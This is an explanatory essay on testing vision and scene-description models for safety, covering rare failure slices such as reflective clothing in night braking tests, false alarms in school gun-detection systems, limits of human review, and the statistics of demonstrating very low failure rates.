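People, vests and dark roads are all common in training images, but a person in an unusual vest, kneeling on a dark road, may hardly appear at all. Stadelmann explains the difficulty with a curve fitted to eleven points. The fitted curve stays near the true one where the points are close together, but in a wide gap no data constrain it, and a flexible curve can swing far from the truth. It still gives a value for every position in the gap, just as a description model produces a sentence for a scene unlike anything in its training.

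Cummings gives the example of a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash, which a vision system may not recognise as a motorcycle. Smaller differences can matter too. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three recent general-purpose ones, on people in different poses and found biases against people with parallel legs, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. Few evaluators would think of straight elbows as a risk factor, but someone standing still at the edge of a road could easily fit all three descriptions.

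### Reflective strips in the dark

The clearest example of a dangerous cluster of errors comes from a test of automatic brakes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. The cars brake if their cameras, combined with radar in two of them, detect a person in the way. These systems don't describe scenes, so the test can't give an error rate for a vision-language model, but it shows how one change of clothing can affect a machine that does well in other conditions.

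The cars drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy moving across a crosswalk in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The researchers tested each outfit with no road lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level that US authorities recommend for crosswalks. The cars used low beams, except in an extra test with high beams and black clothes on an unlit road. The researchers did up to three runs in each set-up and stopped early when the result was clear.

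The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of its 59. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda slowed by these amounts:

| Clothing | Honda, unlit road | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit road | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
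|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |

In the extra test with high beams, the Honda slowed by 40 percent and the Mazda by 68 percent. The Subaru's one collision was in the test with reflective strips at 10 lux, and it had slowed by more than 80 percent before impact.

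Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips at any light level. The same strips help people because they show the body's movement. Kidd and Spivey don't know why the two systems failed, but they suggest that strips on black clothing may have looked like separate pieces instead of a whole person. The Subaru's results show that the technology of the time could do the task.

On average, systems of this kind do prevent crashes. IIHS estimates that they reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent but says the effect on dark roads is negligible, a difference it had reported earlier in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*. The 27 percent figure can be true alongside the collision rates because it compares crashes on real roads, while the collision rates come from a deliberately difficult test. A buyer who knew only the 27 percent figure would expect some protection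 at night, when nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

IIHS's earlier night test did not expose the problem either. The Honda earned an "advanced" rating in that test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly, and recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

The strips in their test were on black clothes, whereas real roadworkers usually wear bright orange or yellow. The motoring association AAA tested this later with a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met the US standard for roadworkers. For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), four newer cars each made five runs in each condition. At night, with low beams and no street lights, they avoided the dummy this often:

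| Car | Standard clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

On average, high-visibility clothing helped slightly. In all five night runs with that clothing, though, the Accord gave no warning and hit the dummy without braking. Five runs are too few to be sure that the clothing made the difference, but the Honda CR-V similarly never slowed for the reflective jacket.

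By day, the four cars avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothing in 19 of 20 runs, which AAA's fact sheet on the test, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), reports as 95 percent. The fact sheet also mentions "complete loss of detection" at night. A brochure that quoted only the daytime result would be accurate but would omit this failure.

Conditions that seem easy to people can be hard for a machine. By day, with the dummy in standard clothes, the Tesla gave warnings but did not brake automatically in any of the five runs. It missed the dummy by less than 25 centimetres in three runs, because the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and hit it in the other two. At night the automatic brakes worked in all five runs.

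### When the scenes change after the test

A slice that hardly affects a test score can become important when the model goes into use. Suppose the deployer sends the first system from the start of this section to work at night, where 40 percent of scenes contain a worker in reflective gear instead of 2 percent. The model's accuracy on each slice stays the same, but its overall accuracy becomes

0.40 × 0 + 0.60 × 0.969 = 0.58

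The supplier's 95 percent was correct, and only the mix of scenes has changed since the test. Engineers call a difference between test conditions and conditions in use *distribution shift*. If the supplier had published its results for each slice, the deployer could have calculated the 58 percent before putting the vehicle into service.

Scenes can also change in ways that no test result covers. Cummings mentions lane markings half covered by snow, signs behind branches and new sensors, which can require a lot of new training data. The city might buy a new type of barrier, or a camera on the roadworks vehicle might slip and point slightly lower. The deployer would then have no earlier score to reweight, because the test set contained nothing like the new scenes.

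The same change can affect models very differently. In the detector study by Li and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN missed 4.5 percent of adults by day and 6.8 percent at night, while ALFNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 27 percent by day and 65 percent at night. For children, the miss rate rose from 26 to 34 percent with Cascade R-CNN and from 49 to 83 percent with ALFNet. The night percentages for children are rough, since they are consistent with a sample of only 71, but they don't support using a single allowance for darkness for every model.

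### Finding slices, and missing them

The simplest way to find a weak slice is to list features that might matter and label the test images for each one. The detector study did this for age, gender, skin tone, brightness, contrast and rain. Labelling is slow and depends on what people can see in the images. The annotators could not tell whether it was raining in 1,856 of them. Fog and snow were too rare to test.

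Checking one feature at a time can also hide a problem that appears when two features combine. Overall, the detectors missed women 1.2 points more often than men, which was not statistically significant. There was almost no difference by day, but at night the gap was 3.4 points, and it was significant for six of the eight detectors.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as night, rain, child and kneeling, make 190 pairs and more than a million full combinations. A test set of 1,000 scenes can contain less than a thousandth of them. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, but the rest are still too many to check one by one.

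Evaluators can use *clustering* to look for weak slices without a list. An encoder turns each test image into a vector, and a program groups images with similar vectors. The evaluators calculate the error rate for each group and try to name what the images in the worst groups have in common. They might find that one of these groups consists mostly of wet roads at dusk, which nobody had thought to label.

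Some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a 5 percent error rate on every kind of scene, and a program divides 1,000 scenes into 50 groups of 20. The chance that at least one group contains four or more errors, an error rate of at least 20 percent, is about 55 percent. Evaluators therefore need to check any suspicious group on new images. Clustering also can only separate scenes that the encoder separates. If images of workers with and without reflective strips have nearly the same vectors, they will end up in the same group, and the group's average will hide the failure.

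Evaluators can also make the scenes they need. Li and colleagues mention DeepTest, which alters real driving images to imitate camera noise, and DeepRoad, which generates driving scenes with a neural network. An evaluator could produce two versions of a scene that differ only in the worker's clothing and compare the descriptions. The braking test did the same with a dummy on a track. Generated images are cheaper but can look unnatural, so Li and colleagues decided not to use them. A generator may also draw rare scenes badly because, like the model under test, it was trained on few examples of them.

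All three methods leave some slices unlisted. Someone has to suspect a feature before labelling it or asking a generator for it, and safety clothing is easy to overlook because people wear it in order to be seen. There is a way to estimate how much is missing, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If evaluators sort their scenes into kinds, the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is roughly

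number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of scenes

If 150 kinds of scene appear only once in a test set of 1,000 scenes, about 15 percent of new scenes will be of a kind the test set lacks. The estimate assumes that new scenes come from the same places and conditions as the old ones. It also depends on how finely people divide scenes into kinds, and it doesn't show whether the model will fail on the missing kinds.

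### Will larger models solve the problem?

Some of these failures have become less common in newer systems, which gives some support to the view that they are limited to weak or old systems and will disappear as models get larger and train on more data. In AAA's night tests, the 2019 cars avoided the dummy in none of 16 runs, while newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. In Wang and Lai's corrected count, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated about half as often per object as LLaVA-1.5-7B. Those two models are almost the same size, so better training probably explains more of the improvement than scale does.

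More data should help with rare combinations too. If one training image in a million shows a worker kneeling behind a barrel, a collection of a billion images contains about a thousand such images. A larger model also has more capacity to learn unusual cases without getting worse at common ones.

But average accuracy can rise without any improvement on the rare slices. Training normally reduces an average error over all examples, so a slice that makes up 2 percent of the data has little influence on the result. Suppose the next version corrects all 30 of the first system's errors on ordinary scenes but none of its errors on workers in reflective gear. Accuracy rises from 95 to 98 percent, but the system remains useless for those workers. Developers can give rare cases more weight in training, but only if they know which cases need it.

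A more accurate detector can miss a smaller share of children even as children make up a larger share of the people it misses. PRNet, the weakest detector, missed 61 percent of children, who made up 4 percent of all the people it missed. Cascade R-CNN missed only 27 percent of children, but they made up 14 percent of the people it missed. These detectors also differ in design and training, so comparing them does not directly test the effect of scale. A direct test would compare small and large versions of one model on the same slices.

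Recent results on building sites and roads are worrying. Without extra training, even the best model in Jiang, Wang and colleagues' safety test named fewer than half of the missing safeguards, and the driving models in *WorkDrive* chose wrong manoeuvres at roadworks. Both studies tested tasks that are less common in training data than ordinary captioning, so one would expect slower progress on them.

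Cummings objects to responding to each failure with more examples, because every new sensor or condition can require another round of data collection. Her article predates current vision-language models, which need far fewer examples to learn a new task than the systems she had in mind. Her objection still applies to failures that nobody has noticed. Engineers could not start collecting pictures of people in reflective strips to fix the problem until two cars had hit a dummy wearing them.

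## What happens when the hazard is rare and people review the alarms?

A camera outside a school may record many thousands of phones, umbrellas and snack bags for every gun. When a hazard is this rare, even an accurate system raises mostly false alarms, so deployers usually ask people to check them. Several US school districts do this with gun-detection software, and they have had trouble with both the software and the checking.

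### How many alarms are real?

The *sensitivity* of an alarm system is the share of real hazards that set it off. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that don't. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that contain the hazard.

Suppose a system examines 10 million objects in people's hands and 100 of them are weapons, a base rate of one in 100,000. With 95 percent sensitivity, it raises an alarm for 95 weapons and misses five. With 95 percent specificity, it also raises an alarm for 5 percent of the 9,999,900 harmless objects, or about 500,000, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real.

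Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any number of objects. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The chance that an object is a weapon and sets off an alarm is b × s. The chance that it is harmless and sets off an alarm is (1 − b) × (1 − c). Every alarm is one or the other, so

share of alarms that are real = (b × s) ÷ [(b × s) + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

In the example, the share of alarms that are real is 0.0000095 ÷ (0.0000095 + 0.0499995), or about 0.019 percent. With 99.99 percent specificity and the same sensitivity, false alarms would fall from 500,000 to about 1,000, but still only 8.7 percent of alarms would be real.

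A larger share of alarms are real when the hazard is more common, just as when the detector is more accurate. In 2024 New York City tested walk-through weapon scanners from the company Evolv in its subway. According to the digital-rights group EFF, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns. If each false positive was a separate scan, specificity was about 96 percent, close to that of the first system in the example. Yet about one alarm in 11 was real, assuming all 12 knives set off the scanner, because roughly one passenger in 230 had a knife. The figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

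### One accuracy figure, many possible systems

If 100 of 10 million objects are weapons, a system with 95 percent accuracy makes 500,000 errors, and at least 499,900 of them are false alarms. The other 100 could be missed weapons or more false alarms, so the system could find every weapon or none. A system that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.999 percent, while missing all 100 weapons.

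Detectors normally give each object a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more weapons but also causes more false alarms. The table shows how this could work for the system with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, assuming that the scores of weapons and harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Weapons found | Weapons missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
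|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 1.7 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | about 500,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| High | 33 | 67 | about 1,000 | 1 in 31 |

At the high threshold, this system has 99.99 percent specificity but misses two weapons in three. To find 95 weapons at that specificity, the supplier would have to build a detector that is better at telling guns from other objects.

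The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes software that scans security footage for guns. In a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This choice is defensible, but it makes the safety of everyone in the footage depend on how people respond to the alarms.

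### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert in its schools in 2023. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, who was 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, with a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
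| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Police found the bag of chips that the system had mistaken for a gun.

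Omnilert's staff had checked the image and passed it to the school system as a possible gun. The company blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen told the Banner that the image looked like a bag of chips. The three officials who cancelled the alert evidently saw no gun either.

Human reviewers corrected the machine's error within two minutes, but the principal noticed the cancellation only after police told her that they had cleared the grounds. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its report. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators wrote that doing this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

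Under the district's procedure, central safety staff decide whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts for information only. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training but could not confirm it because nobody supplied attendance records. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says the report found that this principal had received no Omnilert training.

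Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. WMAR-2 News also reports a finding that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November.

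The Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias in the software. The Banner's explanation is that the program looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This is weak support for the finding, because a program can make more errors on one group without using group membership as an input. Pedestrian detectors, for example, miss children more often than adults, although age is not an input. Comparing false alarm rates between groups of students would be a better test. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. His grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a separate issue from how the software works.

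### Were 99 percent of the alerts false?

In November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Their complaint, citing the Inspector General, says more than 99 percent of alerts in the county's schools were false positives that needed no police response. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* repeats the figure.

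*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article produced with an AI assistant, gives a more careful account of the finding. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required notifying the police. Some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica gun may be a correct detection that needs no armed response, so the share of alerts that were mistaken could be lower than 99 percent.

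The share of useful alarms was much smaller before filtering. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags required a call to the police.

Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across 7,000 cameras, that would be one per camera about every 19 months. If the software checked just one frame a second from each camera, the rate would be one false alarm in 50 million frames. A supplier could truthfully call that detector almost perfect even though the county would have 12 false alarms to deal with every day.

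The complaint also alleges that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90 percent probability of showing a firearm. So few alerts needed the police that the true chance of a real gun was probably far lower than a school official might assume from that score, unless the software very rarely gives scores that high.

The students want damages and a court order, according to *Omnilert*, a page from their legal team at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The order would bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It is reviewing the complaint. No court has ruled on the claims.

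### A clarinet in Florida and a gun in Nashville

In December 2025 a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after an AI system from ZeroEyes mistook a clarinet for a gun (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before they notify anyone, so they apparently made the same mistake. The principal warned parents about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like one.

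ZeroEyes has published little about its error rates. In a general statement to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the company said it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Nobody can calculate specificity or sensitivity from that figure without the number of false alarms and missed guns.

The opposite error, a missed detection, can be fatal. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student and wounded another before killing himself. Omnilert's system was running but raised no alarm. The company told Undark that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running the software. It has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where they can.

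A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026. Matthews reports that he alleges Omnilert did not adequately disclose how far its product depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and a visible weapon. The court has yet to decide the case, but the company's reply shows that the product does depend on these conditions. If only half of all guns ever come into view, a detector that finds 95 percent of visible guns will find fewer than half of all guns, and lowering its threshold will not help it find the ones that are never visible.

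### From alarms to descriptions

These products are object detectors, but the same arithmetic applies to a scene-description model when a program acts every time the model's text mentions a gun, because each mention is then an alarm.

Suppose a child is at the edge of the road in one scene in 10,000 at the roadworks. The model mentions the child in 95 percent of those scenes and hallucinates a child in one in 1,000 of the others. By Bayes' rule, about one in 11 of the children it mentions is real. If the vehicle receives one description a second and brakes for every child mentioned, it will brake for a hallucinated one about every 17 minutes. Outside a primary school at home time, where a child might be present in one scene in ten, 99 percent of the children the same model mentions would be real.

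A finished description comes without a score, so the deployer has no obvious threshold to adjust. Changing the wording of the request can have a similar effect to adjusting a threshold. For example, asking the model to mention anything that might be a child should reduce omissions and increase hallucinations, but the deployer would have to measure by how much.

### Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

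In theory, human review helps a lot. Suppose reviewers reject 99 percent of the first system's false alarms and confirm 90 percent of the real ones. They pass on about 5,000 false alarms and 86 real ones, so one in 60 of the alarms they pass on is real, compared with one in 5,300 before review. At ten seconds an alarm, the review takes about 1,400 hours.

But the reviewers have also dismissed alarms for nine or ten real weapons, and they can't catch the five that the software missed because those never raised an alarm. The calculation also assumes that reviewers reject 99 percent of false alarms, however convincing the images are. Images that fool the software may also be harder for people to judge, as with the Doritos and the clarinet.

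Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewing an alarm is easier in one respect, because the software has already marked the place to look.

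People also learn to ignore alarms when many are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. If one alarm in a hundred were real, a reviewer who did the same would ignore nearly all of them, and 99 percent of the ignored alarms would be false.

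Government Executive (2026) reports that contract guards at US government buildings failed to detect prohibited items in about half of the covert tests that the Government Accountability Office described in 2025. The guards were doing ordinary screening rather than reviewing a machine's alarms, so the figure shows only that a trained person on duty may miss a rare threat.

A machine that is nearly always right causes a different problem, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept its answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent.

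People miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other tasks to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Those whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

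Someone who checks descriptions from the roadworks vehicle could face all these difficulties. At one description a second, the reviewer would barely have time to read each sentence, let alone compare it with the picture. The text "a worker is holding a SLOW sign" may prompt the reviewer to look at the sign, but if the description omits a worker, nothing in the text prompts the reviewer to look for one.

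Airports partly compensate for the rarity of weapons by inserting artificial images of them into bag scans. This gives screeners something to find and lets managers measure how often they miss it. A deployer could change STOP to SLOW, or delete the mention of a worker, in some of the descriptions a reviewer sees, while keeping the altered text away from the vehicle. The deployer would then have a miss rate for the reviewer as well as for the model, but the reviewer's rate would cover only the kinds of error that someone had thought to insert.

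## How much testing would show that dangerous errors are rare enough?

Suppose the supplier tests the roadworks vehicle's model on 1,000 scenes and finds that 950 descriptions are right. Another 1,000 scenes from the same streets might give 942 or 961. The test score estimates the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right over an unlimited number of such scenes. Dangerous errors have to be so rare that even a large test may contain none, and finding none still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often they occur.

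### The interval around a test score

A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit the test result reasonably well. If a model gets a share a of n independent scenes right, the usual approximate 95 percent interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

For 950 correct scenes out of 1,000, this gives 95 percent plus or minus 1.35 points. A more exact method gives 93.5 to 96.3 percent, so the test can't distinguish a model that makes 37 errors per thousand scenes from one that makes 65. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many scenes.

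The "95 percent" in the interval's name describes the method used to calculate it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, explains that if people repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. This differs from a model's confidence in a single answer, such as a probability of 0.95 for the word "STOP" on one sign. Statistical confidence applies to the test as a whole and does not show which descriptions are wrong.

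### No failures so far

The approximate formula fails when a test finds no errors, because the interval then has zero width, as if the model were perfect. A different calculation is needed. If the chance of a dangerous error is p per scene, the chance of getting through n independent scenes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

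p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*, a model that makes no dangerous errors in 1,000 scenes could still have a dangerous error rate as high as 3 in 1,000. A single dangerous error would raise that limit to about 4.7 in 1,000.

The limit on the error rate is much weaker for a small subset of the test images. If the test includes 20 images of workers in reflective gear and the model describes all 20 correctly, its error rate on such workers could still be about 14 percent. Getting the limit below 1 percent takes 299 images without an error. If such workers appear in 2 percent of scenes, a random sample would need about 15,000 scenes to include that many, so it takes less work to photograph them on purpose.

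Track tests have the same weakness. In AAA's night test, the Toyota avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothing in all five runs, but five successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

### From images to hours

Safety targets for machines that run continuously are usually rates per hour. The conversion is

errors per hour = images per second × 3,600 × error rate per image

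At ten images a second, a system with an error rate of 5 percent makes 1,800 errors an hour. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) calculated the accuracy such a system would need to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding rate in the aviation standard he consulted. The answer is 0.99999997, if every wrong image counts as a failure. But even if only one error in 1,000 is dangerous, a system with a 5 percent error rate still makes 1.8 dangerous errors an hour.

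The same hourly total of wrong descriptions can be harmless or deadly, depending on how long each error lasts. If the vehicle is travelling at 25 miles per hour and the model misses a worker in a single image, the vehicle moves about one metre before the model corrects the mistake in the next image. If the model misses him for three seconds, the vehicle moves 34 metres. An hour with 1,800 single-image errors has as many wrong descriptions as an hour with 60 three-second errors. A control program can smooth out the single-image errors by comparing successive descriptions, but it can't do this for the three-second errors, because the successive descriptions all contain the same mistake.

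Neighbouring images usually share the cause of an error, such as the worker's clothing, the light or the barrel in front of him. If errors were independent, the chance of missing him ten times in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If one cause affects all ten images, the chance could be close to 5 percent. Multiplying error rates across video frames can therefore understate the risk by a factor of billions.

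Repeated images also make a test set look larger than it is. If n images come from clips of m images each, and r is the correlation between errors within a clip, the test is worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent images. With 1,000 images in 50 clips of 20 and a correlation of 0.9, that is only 55, and the interval around the score is about four times as wide. For the roadworks vehicle, a better unit is the *encounter*, meaning one approach to one worker. The system fails an encounter if it doesn't report the worker in time for the vehicle to stop.

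### How rare is rare enough?

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). A safety function is a complete protective action, such as stopping for a person, and only dangerous failures count. For functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, each level covers a band of failure rates per hour. For functions needed less often, such as an emergency shutdown, each level covers a band of probabilities of failure each time the function is needed. The last column uses the rule of three to give the failure-free hours needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system's hourly rate is below the upper end of its band.

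| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure per use, if rarely used | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300 million |

A rate of 1.8 dangerous errors an hour per vehicle is 180,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1, unless other parts of the system catch most of them. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure Pappas mentioned, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one vehicle would take 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand would take 342 years.

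Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a critical aircraft system still allows about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so a much weaker target for each would be hard to defend.

IEC 61508 does not resolve this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability that way.

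### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers analyzed this problem for ordinary software long before vision-language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

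Running tests faster than real time works for a system that handles few inputs, as Butler and Finelli agree. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 months instead of 1.14 million years. But at ten images a second, three billion hours come to about 100 trillion images. Computers can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them, but someone would have to record them all first. Testers would also have to determine whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it.

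Developers might also fix errors as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over six rounds of fixes. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Errors on a vision model's rare slices are likely to follow the same pattern.

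Using two models doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. A worker half hidden behind a barrel, for example, is hard for any model that works from the camera image. If each model missed one worker in 100,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same worker only once in ten billion encounters. Testers can't assume independence, so they would have to measure how often the two models fail together, which takes as many encounters as testing a single system with the same target.

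Littlewood and Strigini also approach the question from a Bayesian point of view, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief that evidence can change. Suppose an observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. This is less than the three billion from the rule of three, because an even chance is a weaker requirement than 95 percent confidence, but it is just as impractical.

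For road vehicles, Kalra and Paddock used human drivers as the benchmark. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

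More common failures are much easier to test for. The engineer Peter Bishop used one of the report's graphs to estimate that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, added that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as the human drivers, with the same frequency, so a million sunny miles on wide roads would not be enough.

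Testing can therefore support modest claims. If a vehicle completed 30,000 independent encounters with no failures, a deployer could say with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, plant designers couldn't assume a failure rate lower than that for safety-critical software, so they had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms.

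### Making rare events common in a simulator

If dangerous scenes are rare on the road, testers can create more of them in a simulator and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes the steps. Engineers first build a model of normal operation that gives each situation s its real-world probability P(s). They then choose a second set of probabilities, Q(s), that makes harmful situations much more common, and run N simulations with it. Each harmful result counts for P(s) ÷ Q(s) instead of one:

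estimated chance of harm = (sum of P(s) ÷ Q(s) over the harmful runs) ÷ N

For example, suppose a worker kneels behind a barrel in one real scene in 10,000, and the simulator includes this situation in half of its scenes. In 1,000 simulated scenes, the model misses the worker 40 times. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 40 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or eight in a million scenes. With ordinary sampling, testers would need 125,000 scenes on average to see one such miss.

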